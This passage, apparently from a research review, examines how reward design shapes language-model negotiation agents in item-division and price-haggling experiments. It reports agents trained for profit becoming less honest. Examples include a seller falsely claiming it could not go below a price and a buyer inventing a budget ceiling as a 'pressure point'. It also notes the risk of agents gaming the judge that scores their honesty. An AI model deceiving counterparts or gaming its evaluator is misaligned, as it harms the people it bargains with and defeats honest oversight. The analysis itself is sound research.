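Sunder et al. then had 38 colleagues play against the agents. The agents' average scores ranged only from 0.57 to 0.61. The people averaged 0.62 and 0.57 against the two prosocial agents, but only 0.44 and 0.39 against the two selfish ones. The agents trained with the selfish reward therefore led mostly because people scored less against them. However, players received a prize for each game in which they outscored the agent, so some may have rejected a profitable deal because it would have left them behind.

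A fifth agent was rewarded for shared points, measured as the sum of both sides' rewards. At each turn, it chose which of the four existing agents would make the offer. It learned to start with a selfish agent and switch to the prosocial ones later. Against people, it scored 0.57 to their 0.56 and reached a deal 88% of the time. Because this reward depends only on the outcome, it does not discourage a greedy opening offer that a later concession can make up for.

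### A training partner that refuses

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) reused the books, hats and balls task, with the same data and kind of network as Lewis and colleagues. They argue that the selfish agent drove people away because it had trained with a partner that agreed too readily. That partner imitated human conversations, most of which end in a deal. In one published conversation, it accepted a division that gave the selfish agent 8 points and itself none.

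They tested two remedies, a different reward and a different training partner. For an agent that scores *x* when its partner scores *y*, the reward is

*x* − *a* × max(0, *y* − *x*) − *b* × max(0, *x* − *y*).

The second term penalises the agent for having less than its partner, and the third for having more. Setting *a* and *b* to zero gives the selfish reward. For the fair reward, Chawla and colleagues set both to 0.75. An 8–4 division then earns the agent 8 − 0.75 × 4, or 5, which is less than the 6 it would earn from a 6–6 division.

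The researchers trained an agent with each of the two rewards against each of three partners: the imitation agent, a selfish agent and a fair agent. The selfish and fair partners had already trained against the imitation agent. If a training conversation reached 20 messages without agreement, both sides scored zero. Each of the six new agents then negotiated with nearly 100 people.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
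|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The self-interested agent failed to reach a deal most often when it had trained with an accommodating partner. It rarely lost a deal by asking for too much when training with the imitation agent or the fair agent. A selfish partner refused to give in, so the agent earned nothing until it made concessions. It therefore learned to compromise even though its reward contained no fairness term.

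The six agents did not differ significantly in the points they earned for themselves. In negotiations that ended in a deal, the selfish agents averaged 6.79 points and the fair ones 6.28, but the selfish agents lost this advantage by closing fewer deals.

People earned at least as much with the selfish agent from the selfish pairing as with any fair agent, but rated it less likeable, at about 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.8 to 3.9 for the fair agents. Chawla and colleagues credit it with finding creative deals that help both sides. In one deal they publish, the person scored 10 and the agent 7. The person cared only about the book, and the agent took the ball and two of the three hats. The agent lost a point by giving up the third hat, which was worth nothing to the person.

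The training partner mattered even more when agents negotiated with copies of themselves. Two copies of the selfish agent trained with the imitation agent averaged about 1 point each, because they usually failed to reach a deal. Two copies of the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner averaged 5.9 points each.

An agent trained with a selfish partner does not always learn restraint. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game in which negotiations cannot fail. Two language models know each other's values for the hats, books and balls, and each submits claims without discussion. If the claims on an item add up to more than the supply, the program divides the item in proportion to the claims.

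Suppose there is one hat, worth 10 points to A and 1 to B, and one book, worth 1 to A and 10 to B. If each claims only its favourite, both earn 10. If A also claims the book, they split it, so A earns 10.5 and B drops to 5. If both claim everything, each earns 5.5. Each gains half a point by claiming everything, whatever the other does.

When Piche and colleagues trained several language models to maximize their own rewards, average rewards settled at the level that mutual greed produces. The models played repeated rounds, so they could have responded to greed or restraint in kind, but this training did not teach them to. An agent that yields in this game only loses more, whereas in the game that Chawla and colleagues used, two stubborn agents earn nothing, so a selfish agent has a reason to yield.

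### From shared to opposed points

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a single formula for cooperative and competitive rewards. If the first player's objects are worth *X* points to it and the second player's are worth *Y* to the second, their rewards are

*R*₁ = *X* + λ*Y* and *R*₂ = *Y* + λ*X*.

When λ is 1, each player earns the two players' combined points. When λ is 0, each earns its own points, as in the original game. When λ is −1, each earns its own points minus the other's, which makes the game zero-sum.

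The model was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. In each of up to ten rounds of training, it played 500 games against itself, and Liao and colleagues then trained it to imitate the conversations with above-average rewards. This is simpler than the policy-gradient methods described earlier, because each conversation is either kept or discarded, and those kept are not weighted by their scores. The table gives results before and after training. A deal is efficient if neither player could score more without the other scoring less.

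| Measure | Own points (λ = 0) | Shared points (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in self-play | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Reward with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Deals in self-play | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Deals with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Efficient deals in self-play | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Efficient deals with people | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

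The two columns of rewards are on different scales because a shared reward counts both players' points. Two copies trained on their own points averaged 5.8 each, or 11.6 together, while two copies trained on shared points averaged 12.1 together. Sharing the reward therefore added only about half a point to the total in self-play. It made deals much more efficient, but slightly fewer games ended in a deal.

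Nearly all of the improvement came from finishing more games. The untrained model invented objects, contradicted itself and almost never entered a division that matched the other copy's. When the model played against people for its own points, later versions scored higher than earlier ones overall. That trend disappeared when Liao and colleagues looked only at games that ended in a deal, so there was no sign that the model had learned to bargain better against people.

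The reward changed how much the model revealed. When the model was rewarded for shared points, conversations grew longer and it often told its partner exactly what each object was worth to it. Conversations grew shorter when it was rewarded for its own points.

Liao and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to flag messages that misstated the player's values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% under the own-points reward and from 24% to 4% under the shared one. Liao and colleagues contrast this result with the deception Lewis and colleagues described, and suggest that sending mostly honest messages can be a reasonable strategy even for players with competing interests.

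The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion because it counts lies and mistakes together. A model that stops referring to hats that don't exist will score better even if it lies as often as before. The measure would also miss the tactic from 2017, because asking for a book that is worthless to the model and later giving it up doesn't misstate a value or break an agreement.

### What failed under strict competition

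With λ at −1, a player who would end up with fewer points than the other does better by refusing the deal, like the rice seller who cared only about his lead. The only divisions that neither player has a reason to refuse are ties, which give both a reward of 0, the same as no deal. Two players who understand the game therefore have nothing to gain from an agreement.

The average reward in self-play is also zero by definition, so it cannot show whether the model is improving. Liao and colleagues instead had each version play 100 games against GPT-4. The model got better at reaching agreements with itself but no better against GPT-4, and in early trials it routinely failed to reach agreements with people. The researchers describe this as overfitting to self-play.

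This result is the reverse of what theory might suggest. Self-play provably finds optimal strategies in some strictly competitive games, given a sufficiently capable model and enough computing power, but there is no such guarantee for games with shared interests. The training method probably explains part of the failure. Games with a positive score were so rare that Liao and colleagues also trained the model on games that scored zero but ended in an agreement, which taught it to agree even though agreeing earned it nothing. The experiment shows that this method did not produce a good competitor, but it does not show that opposed rewards cannot produce one.

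### SocialRL and its reference deal

By 2026, small language models could usually finish such a game without special training. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a Microsoft Research paper, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a different fault, which is that an assistant trained to be agreeable may abandon its user's position as soon as the other side objects. Their method, SocialRL, uses reinforcement learning to make a 4-billion-parameter model concede less easily. They applied it to six tasks, including Deal or No Deal.

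The agent receives one reward at the end of each game, based on how its result compares with a reference deal. To find that deal, the program lists every efficient division in which neither player would prefer the other's objects to its own. Each player's values add up to 10, so both score at least 5 in these divisions. The reference point *m* is the most the agent could score in any of them, divided by 10. If no such division exists, the program uses the efficient division that comes closest to meeting this condition.

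If *z* is the agent's actual score divided by 10, its reward is

*r* = [σ((*z* − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)] / [σ((1 − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)],

where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) is an S-shaped curve. The reward runs from 0 for no points to 1 for all 10, and rises fastest around the reference point. In the earlier three-item example, only the 6–5 division qualifies, so *m* is 0.6 for A. Scores of 4, 6, 8 and 10 then earn about 0.27, 0.54, 0.82 and 1.

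The reference deal is fair, but the reward depends on the agent's own points. A higher score always brings a higher reward, and for a given score the agent gains nothing by leaving its partner better off. The curve changes the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose A is sure of 6 points but could hold out for all 10 and risk getting nothing. If the reward equalled its points, holding out would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 60%. With this curve, the threshold is 54%. If A is sure of 8 points, the curve raises the threshold from 80% to 82%.

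After training, the model's average score in Deal or No Deal rose from 5.83 to 6.56 points out of 10, close to the 6.65 of the much larger GPT-5.5. Its behavior changed most after its partner turned down an offer. In one game, hats and balls were worth 5 points each to the untrained model and books were worth nothing, but it settled for a single book when its partner resisted. The trained model was more likely to keep the valuable objects and make a counter-offer. Explicit rejections rose to about 14% of its actions, compared with at most 3% across the untrained models.

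Hua and colleagues saw a similar change in a game where two campers divide food, water and firewood. Training with the reward lowered the share of games in which the agent conceded too much from 17.3% to 13.6%, while training it only to imitate example negotiations raised that share to 29.4%.

They also report that no-deals in Deal or No Deal fell from 4.5% to 0.5%. The 4.5% comes from another imitation-only version that they built for comparison, not from the untrained model, and reinforcement learning in this game did not start from that version. The drop is therefore the difference between two ways of training the same model, not a measure of what reinforcement learning changed.

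With reinforcement learning, the agent almost always reached a deal, but the share of games in which it earned nothing fell less, from 4.7% to 2.5%. If it always earned nothing without a deal, the rest of these games ended in deals that gave it nothing, and such deals rose from 0.2% to 2.0% of all games.

Hua and colleagues do not report the partner's score in Deal or No Deal, and the agent's score is a poor guide to it. In two conversations mentioned above, the partner got 10 points when the agent got 7, and none when the agent got 8. Reaching deals more often would tend to help the partner and firmer bargaining would tend to hurt it, so the total could have moved either way.

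Training also affected honesty in one of the price-haggling tasks. Buyers cited market prices more often, although the task gave them none, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that some of these claims were fabricated. Most of the increase came from imitating examples before reinforcement learning began, when the share of messages mentioning market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6%.

### How much of the difference is due to the reward?

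Chawla and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the reward, because their six agents started from the same model and data and trained for about the same number of conversations. When the training partner was the imitation agent, changing the reward from selfish to fair raised the combined points of agent and person from 10.28 to 11.71. Keeping the selfish reward but changing the partner to a selfish agent raised the total from 10.28 to 12.09. With the selfish partner, the fair reward gave a lower total, 11.39, though the difference is about the size of its standard error. The training partner mattered at least as much as the reward, and it may determine whether a fair reward helps.

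Agents trained with the same reward can also score differently in different studies. Chawla and colleagues (2023) describe their first selfish agent as equivalent to the own-points agent from Lewis and colleagues (2017). Against people, the 2017 agent scored 4.3 and reached a deal 67% of the time, while the 2023 agent scored 5.6 and reached a deal 80% of the time. The two studies recruited people from different websites, and the 2023 agent trained on about 16,000 conversations instead of about 4,000. The 1.3-point gap between the two agents is larger than the gap between any two of the six agents in the 2023 study.

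When Liao and colleagues changed λ, they changed the reward for both sides. Their human players earned 20 cents a point, so with shared points they could earn more by helping the model. Before any training, the model scored 4.6 with people in the shared game and 0.8 in the own-points game. Part of the difference between the two games therefore comes from how people behaved rather than from the model's training.

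Training on human conversations can also produce much of the improvement. In a separate test, Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to imitate 300 human conversations in which the players had scored points. Its score against people rose from 0.7 to 4.8, almost as high as the 4.9 it reached after ten rounds of self-play. Scores also depend on the starting model. The model Hua and colleagues used averaged 5.83 points before they trained it, about what GPT-3.5 averaged after all of its self-play, though against different partners.

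The agent's reward most consistently affects how the other party fares. When Sunder and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues tested agents with people, the choice of reward hardly changed the agents' own average scores. When a selfish reward made a clear difference, people earned less and more negotiations failed. A study that reports only the agent's score, as SocialRL does for Deal or No Deal, would miss most of that effect.

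## Haggling over a price: training for profit and honesty

In the games with books, hats and balls, the researchers did not count deliberate lies, so it remained unclear whether a selfish reward teaches an agent to lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues scored agents' honesty before and after training them for profit. Their agents bargain only over price, so in any completed deal one side's gain is the other's loss.

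### Two prices at once

In each round, the buyer and the seller each write a short private note on strategy, a public message and a price. They do this at the same time, so neither sees the other's new price first. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one negotiation over a kilogram of rice, the buyer offered $2.30 while the seller asked for $2.65, so they went on to a second round. The buyer then offered $2.45 and the seller asked for $2.42, so they traded at $2.435. Untrained models had six rounds to reach a deal, and agents in training had four.

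Under this rule, a seller gains sooner by asking for more than by writing a better message. If he asks for 10 cents more, but still no more than the buyer offers, the sale price rises by 5 cents in the same round. His message can only affect what the buyer offers in the next round.

The goods were items such as bread, salt and bananas, although the paper's title mentions used cars. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 4,561 scenarios at prices from $1 to $10,000, and used the first ten from the cheapest group. For each negotiation, the program drew the seller's reservation price from the lower half of the item's price range and the buyer's from the upper half, so there was always a price that could benefit both.

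The agents bargained under four information conditions: both knew each other's reservation price, only the seller knew the buyer's, only the buyer knew the seller's, or neither knew the other's. An agent that didn't know the other's price knew only the range it fell in and that every price in that range was equally likely.

The judge was GPT-5.2, which did not see the private notes. Besides scoring honesty on the scale described earlier, it scored credulity from 0 to 4. An agent that questions or ignores everything scores 0, one that weighs claims critically scores 2, and one that trusts the other side to its own detriment scores 4. When only one agent was informed, the judge scored that agent's honesty and the other's credulity. When neither was informed, it scored both agents on both scales. It skipped the negotiations in which both knew everything.

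### Five models before any training

Each of five models first negotiated against itself. The table gives the seller's average share of the surplus in completed deals, calculated using the published deviations from an even split.

| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
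| GPT-5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The two sides split the surplus fairly evenly when they had equal knowledge, but when only one was informed, the uninformed side did better. Uninformed buyers took 58% to 71% of the surplus, and uninformed sellers took 63% to 68%. Standard theories of bargaining with private information predict instead that the informed side captures most of the gain.

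Miceli-Barone and colleagues also report that every model earned about half of the surplus when they averaged over both roles and all conditions. They call this the fair-split point, but the buyer's and seller's shares add up to 1 at any price, so a model that plays both roles averages exactly one half per completed deal even if the seller takes everything. An average close to 0.5 shows only that nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal.

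The researchers suggest that the informed side did worse because its false claims were not credible enough to move the price, while the other side's opening price contained no claim to doubt. In another passage, they blame trusting, uninformed agents for conceding too much, which would have pushed prices the other way. A simpler explanation is that knowing the other side's limit makes an agent open more modestly. In a negotiation over bottled water, the buyer could pay up to $4.88 and knew that the seller would accept $3.03, but it opened at $3.50, 47 cents more than it needed to offer. The seller, who knew only a range, opened at $4.75, 13 cents below the most the buyer could pay. They settled at $4.10, which gave the seller 58% of the surplus. An uninformed seller can also ask for more than the buyer is able to pay, which an informed seller has little reason to try. This is only one conversation,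 but comparing opening prices across the four conditions would test the explanation.

The judge already rated the informed agents as dishonest. In the two conditions where only one side was informed, their average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, where 2 is neutral. Outright lies were rare, and most of the low scores came from misleading claims and strategic silence. When neither side was informed, sellers averaged between 0.96 and 1.35 and buyers between 1.45 and 1.81.

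In one of the lies, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could sell a loaf of bread elsewhere for $1.32 told the buyer, "I can't go below $2.30." It sold the loaf for exactly $2.30, taking 74% of the surplus, and the judge gave it 0 for honesty. A GPT-5.2 seller of bananas volunteered its true minimum of $1.20 and still sold for $1.55, taking 44% of the surplus, and the judge gave it 3 for honesty.

The averages do not support the impression these two sales might give that lying is profitable. Informed agents misled their counterparts and still got less than half of the surplus on average. Comparing the models doesn't show whether lying is profitable either, because each model's share had to be about half, however honest it was.

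### Training one side for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off to save computing time. They trained it separately as a buyer that knew the seller's reservation price and as a seller that knew the buyer's. The other party was always the untrained model. The reward was the share of the surplus described earlier, or zero if there was no deal. A small penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

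Each experiment was run with two training algorithms: GRPO, the group-comparison method described earlier, and CISPO, a variant that limits large updates differently. The table compares each trained agent with the untrained model in negotiations with the same reservation prices and information as in training. Prices and gains are fractions of the surplus, and honesty is on the 0 to 4 scale.

| Trained agent | Change in price | Change in own gain | Change in honesty |
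|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

With a surplus of $1, the trained buyers paid about 45 cents less than the untrained one. All four agents gained and became less honest. Honesty also fell when neither side knew the other's limit, and sellers' honesty fell further in that setting, by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO.

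The CISPO seller went furthest, with an average price above the buyer's reservation price by 2.5% of the surplus, so buyers would, on average, have done slightly better to walk away. The buyer's average result fell from a gain of 0.63 to a loss of 0.03. Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe this as their clearest case of direct monetary harm to the other party.

The harm also required a mistake by the buyer. Under the midpoint rule, the price cannot exceed the buyer's own offer, so a buyer who paid more than its limit must first have offered more than its limit. The untrained model did this often enough that the average price exceeded its limit, and the simulation did not prevent it. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues trained their buyer, their program intervened whenever the seller broke its cost limit, so the buyer could not profit from the seller's errors. The losses in the study by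 Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore reflect the weakness of an untrained 8-billion-parameter buyer as well as the seller's training.

The CISPO seller pushed harder and obtained higher prices than the GRPO seller, but its own gain rose by only 0.18, compared with 0.31 for the GRPO seller. This was partly because it closed 28 fewer deals per hundred negotiations than the untrained seller, while the GRPO seller closed 13 fewer. Its behaviour resembles the excessive demands in the pie bargain. Ranking the rewards can favour such demands and may have contributed here. When the researchers retrained the buyers without ranking, the price effect shrank by 0.05 to 0.09 of the surplus. The CISPO buyer's drop in honesty halved, while the GRPO buyer's shrank only from 0.35 to 0.30. The researchers didn't repeat this check for sellers.

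Some of the seller figures are inconsistent. According to the caption, they cover only completed deals, in which every cent added to the price costs the buyer exactly one cent. But the CISPO seller's price rose by 0.47 of the surplus while the buyer's result fell by 0.66. The two numbers probably describe different sets of negotiations, so it is clearer that the buyer did worse than by how much.

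The two trained sellers had learned to ask for high prices while they could see how much the buyer could pay, and they kept doing so when neither side knew the other's limit. Both raised the price of the deals they closed by nearly half of the surplus, but they earned less overall than the untrained seller, by 0.10 with GRPO and 0.28 with CISPO. The buyer also ended up worse off.

### One model on both sides

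In the self-play runs, one model learned to buy and to sell under all four information conditions. The researchers then tested it as the buyer, as the seller and in both roles at once. The table gives the change in price compared with a pair of untrained models, with GRPO before the slash and CISPO after it. A positive number means a higher price, which is better for the seller.

| Role of the trained model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
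|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | −0.03 / −0.06 | −0.08 / −0.12 | −0.01 / −0.05 | −0.05 / −0.09 |
| Seller | +0.12 / +0.11 | +0.09 / +0.09 | +0.23 / +0.24 | +0.18 / +0.27 |
| Both | +0.07 / +0.06 | +0.01 / −0.04 | +0.19 / +0.22 | +0.15 / +0.23 |

The model became a much tougher seller than buyer. When it played itself, prices were higher than the untrained pair's in every condition except the one in which only the seller was informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that prices did not settle at the midpoint, though the increase could have brought them closer to it where the untrained pair's prices favoured buyers.

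The rules would not have kept them there. Suppose that a seller will accept no less than $1, a buyer will pay no more than $2, and both name $1.80 in the last round. If the seller asks for more or the buyer offers less, there is no deal and neither gains anything. Neither can do better by changing its price alone, so $1.80 is stable, and so are $1.20 and $1.50. Self-play can stop at any of these prices, and where it stops may depend on the model's habits before training or on which role improves first. The two sides can behave differently even though one model plays both, because the model's instructions specify its role.

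Self-play training also led to fewer deals, which lowered total welfare. The largest loss Miceli-Barone and colleagues report, 0.14 of the surplus, occurred when the self-play model sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit. When the model played itself in that condition, the loss was 0.08, or about eight more failed negotiations per hundred. When only the buyer was informed, the CISPO model playing itself gained 0.15 as a seller and lost 0.22 as a buyer, so total welfare fell from 0.90 to 0.83.

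Chawla and colleagues found that a selfish agent learned to compromise when its training partner refused bad deals. In the price negotiation, a failed deal also earned nothing, but the self-play model still closed fewer deals than before. Training with an equally selfish partner therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to compromise. The difference between the games could matter, because an agent dividing books and hats can give up items it values little, while an agent haggling over a price can concede only money.

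### Tougher prices, the same pleasantries

Miceli-Barone and colleagues publish a conversation from a self-play run in which the buyer can pay up to $6.17 for 5 kilograms of salt and the seller will accept as little as $4.52. The conversation looks quite different from what a falling honesty score suggests, which is that an agent has learned to tell better lies.

Before training, the buyer offered its entire $6.17 in the first round, the seller asked for $5.50, and they traded at $5.84. After training with CISPO, the buyer opened at $5.50 and the seller at $7.00. They traded in the second round at $6.50, 33 cents more than the buyer would have paid elsewhere. Their first messages hardly changed with training, and both sides still wrote that they wanted a good or fair price and hoped to agree on one. The researchers conclude that the failure is in the offers, not the language.

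The bargaining rule makes this outcome plausible. A higher asking price immediately brings more reward if the buyer goes along with it, while a more persuasive sentence brings more only if it changes the other model's next offer. The penalty for drifting from the original model may also have contributed, because changing a few digits alters much less of the text than rewriting the message.

In the salt negotiation, the judge gave the seller 2 for honesty before training and 0 afterwards, although the trained seller's first message made no factual claim. The seller may have lied in the second round. The judge, which saw the offers along with the true limits, may also have treated the $7.00 price as dishonest in itself. But asking $7.00 for salt that the seller could sell elsewhere for $4.52 is a lie only if an asking price counts as a claim about the seller's limit, and most people who haggle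 would say it doesn't. If the judge scored offers this way, the lower honesty scores and the higher prices are partly the same finding.

The researchers could easily test whether the judge is reacting to prices or words by giving it the untrained model's messages with the trained model's prices, and then the reverse. If the first combination scores as badly as the trained agent does, the judge is reacting to prices.

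Other experiments have found that training changes what agents say as well as the prices they reach. The 30-billion-parameter buyer trained by Liu and colleagues opened one negotiation at $10 and later falsely said that it could go no higher than $30. Its private reasoning described the final offer as a way to create a "strong pressure point". The untrained version opened at $50 and offered its full $56 budget one turn later. The trained buyer was larger than Qwen3-8B and could reason before it wrote. It also took turns with a seller that could not sell below cost, so it had no pricing errors to exploit and more to gain from persuasion. Liu and colleagues did not measure honesty, so nobody knows how often the buyer lied.

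In a third study, by Tabacof and Joglekar, the two larger sellers, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, also learned to open aggressively, naming contract terms before the buyer had said anything. At the higher of two learning rates, the 12-billion-parameter seller did this in 77% of negotiations, up from 2%, and the 31-billion-parameter seller did it in almost all of them. Those opening terms were worth about 0.13 more to the sellers, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the deals they eventually signed. At the lower rate, about nine tenths of the sellers' improvement came from worse results for the buyers, with no detectable change in the two sides' combined result. At the higher rate, about half did, and the combined result rose. Tabacof and Joglekar did not measure honesty either. The three studies are better evidence that training for profit makes offers tougher than that it makes agents better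 liars.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training raised buyers' credulity scores by about 0.11 points when neither side was informed. The effect appeared in about ten separate training runs and was slightly larger in self-play. But buyers did not become more trusting when they faced an informed seller, and sellers trained on their own became less trusting, by between 0.26 and 0.65 points. The buyers' increase could also come from how the conversation went rather than from anything they had learned about whom to trust, since the honesty scores of untrained sellers in the same experiments fell by as much as 0.12 when they faced a trained buyer.

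One of these scores suggests that the GRPO seller may have learned to write more persuasively. The same untrained buyer scored 0.46 points higher for credulity against the GRPO seller than against an untrained one, so the difference must come from the seller's behaviour. It probably does not just reflect the judge rating buyers who pay more as more credulous, because the CISPO seller obtained even higher prices and the buyer's credulity score barely changed.

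### What a comparison run would need to show

The paired comparisons indicate that this model scored lower for honesty after training for profit than before. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the deception to profit maximisation alone, but that is less certain because they trained no agent on any other reward. Reinforcement learning might lower a small model's honesty score whatever the reward, for instance by making its messages vaguer or its offers more erratic.

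The simplest control would be to train the same model on a reward of 1 for any deal and 0 for none, so that the price does not affect the reward. If this model's honesty held steady, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that the profit reward caused the 0.35-point drop in honesty, whereas an equal drop would mean that the profit reward was not the cause.

A second run could add a penalty for deception to the profit reward, much as Abdulhai and colleagues have already combined task success with a deception measure. The researchers should report how much profit the agent loses by being honest. If it still raised its gain by about 0.34, as the GRPO buyer did, the dishonesty was a by-product of training that developers could remove with little loss of profit. If most of the gain disappeared, the profit had depended on deceiving the seller. The researchers would have to test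 honesty with something other than the judge that supplied the reward, since the agent may learn to score well with that judge without being honest. Whenever an agent in the simulation states its lowest or highest price, a program can check it against the true one.

A third run could reward even splits instead of profit. It would need to bring prices close to the midpoint without losing deals. The researchers would still have to score honesty, because two agents can reach an even split while lying to each other. If honesty recovered as prices moved back toward the midpoint, that would suggest the agents had misled each other mainly to gain an advantage.

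All of these runs should use several counterparts, because an agent's gains can depend heavily on whom it faces, as both Liu et al. and Tabacof and Joglekar found. In the existing experiments, the trained agents met only the untrained Qwen3-8B or a copy of themselves. At least one counterpart should be unable to trade beyond its own limit, so that the agent cannot profit from a simple pricing error. Each run should also be repeated from several random starts, to see whether results differ more between reward functions than between runs with the same one.

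Even then, the results would apply to a narrow kind of trade. The goods were commodities that cost under $10 and had a known market price, so a seller could lie about his costs or the going rate but had little to hide about the product. Someone selling a used car could also lie about faults that the buyer cannot see. Each negotiation was a one-off, so a seller who lied did not risk losing a repeat customer. A larger model that can reason before it writes might find lies that Qwen3-8B did not, but it might also avoid some lies because they are too risky. All the scores came from GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five negotiators it judged, so human raters should check at least a sample of them.

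An honesty penalty could also raise honesty scores without leaving the buyer any better off. An agent that says nothing gets the neutral score of 2, which is higher than the average for any of the five untrained models. An agent could get the same score by writing only pleasantries while still asking for $7.00. The comparison should therefore report how often each agent's counterpart gets a worse price than it would have on the open market.

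## What the reward pays when there is no deal

Suppose a seller's cost is $10 and a buyer's final offer is $9. The seller should refuse, because he would lose $1 by selling and nothing by keeping the goods. Whether a trained agent learns to refuse depends on how its reward function scores a sale at a loss compared with no deal. The table shows three ways a developer might score them, in dollars.

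| Scoring rule | Reward for selling at $9 | Reward for no deal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses count and no deal earns 0 | −1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Losses are cut off at 0 and no deal earns 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Losses count and no deal costs 2 | −1 | −2 | Accept |

Under the third rule, the agent does best to accept any final offer above $8. A developer might add a penalty for failing to reach a deal because her agent walks away too often, but the penalty would also lower the agent's reservation price from $10 to $8.

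The second rule can teach an agent to accept losing deals, even though it leaves the agent indifferent between a losing deal and no deal, because an agent doesn't learn each decision separately. Suppose half of the final offers it receives are $9 and half are $12. Under this rule, an agent earns an average of $1 whether it accepts both or only the $12 offers, and nothing if it refuses both. Training therefore makes accepting more likely, and the reward gives the agent no reason to make an exception for $9. If losses counted, accepting everything would average only 50 cents, while accepting only the $12 offers would still average $1.

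### How hard an agent can press

The reward for no deal also affects an agent that already has a profitable offer. Suppose a buyer offers $12, which would earn the seller $2, and the seller could hold out for $15, which would earn $5, at the risk of losing the sale. If the reward for no deal is 0, holding out is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 40%. If the reward is −2, the chance has to be above 57%. In general, an agent sure of a gain *u* should hold out for a larger gain *v* only if the chance of success exceeds (*u* − *d*) / (*v* − *d*), where *d* is the reward for no deal. A penalty makes *d* negative, which makes the agent more cautious.

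In the pie bargain, this caution helps the other party. When B's minimum could be anything from 0 to the whole pie, a selfish A did best to demand half, and half of its deals failed. If each failure lowers A's reward by 0.3, its average reward from demanding *x* is *x*(1 − *x*) − 0.3*x*, which is highest at *x* = 0.35. Only 35% of deals then fail. A's average share falls from 0.25 to about 0.23, while B's rises from 0.25 to about 0.42, even though A's reward doesn't count B's share.

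### When a refusal and a loss earn the same

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) used a reward that counted any loss as zero. They trained Qwen3 language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to haggle over consumer goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each party knew only its own reservation price. In about 35% of the scenarios, the buyer's limit was below the seller's cost, so no price could suit both. The models made binding offers through commands, separately from their messages, so a program could detect exactly when one accepted a losing price.

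The training had two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had held with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 and learned by reinforcement from the reward

*R* = 0.5*F* + 0.5*E* + 0.5*K* + *U*.

*F* is the fraction of the model's messages that contain a readable command, and *E* is the fraction of those commands that run. *K* measures consistency, and falls if the model accepts a worse deal than one it rejected earlier or proposes worse terms than those its opponent has already turned down. *U* is the model's share of the surplus, which is zero if there is no deal or the model makes a deal at a loss. A seller that makes no formatting errors and bargains consistently therefore gets a reward of 1.5 for walking away, 1.5 for selling below cost and 2 for an even split.

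The table shows how two sellers changed. They trained against GPT-4.1 but never against o3-mini. Each percentage comes from 400 negotiations.

| Seller | Opponent | Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | GPT-4.1 | Deals when one was possible | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14 billion | o3-mini | Deals when one was possible | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
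| 8 billion | GPT-4.1 | Losing sales when no deal suited both | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| 8 billion | o3-mini | Losing sales when no deal suited both | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |

Imitation trained the models to hold out for good terms. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller seller's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 32.5% to 60.6%, and it almost stopped selling at a loss. The larger seller also took a bigger share, but it failed to close about half of the deals that could have benefited both sides. Reinforcement learning then trained the models to close deals, and the larger seller went back to agreeing almost every time. Its share of the surplus ended at 40.2%, about where it had been before any training.

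Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. Only closing a deal could raise *U* above zero, so training favoured closing. When no deal can suit both parties, a seller that refuses and a seller that accepts a loss both get zero for *U*. Comparing attempts within a group adds to the problem, because the model can learn about formatting and consistency from a group of such attempts but not about when to refuse.

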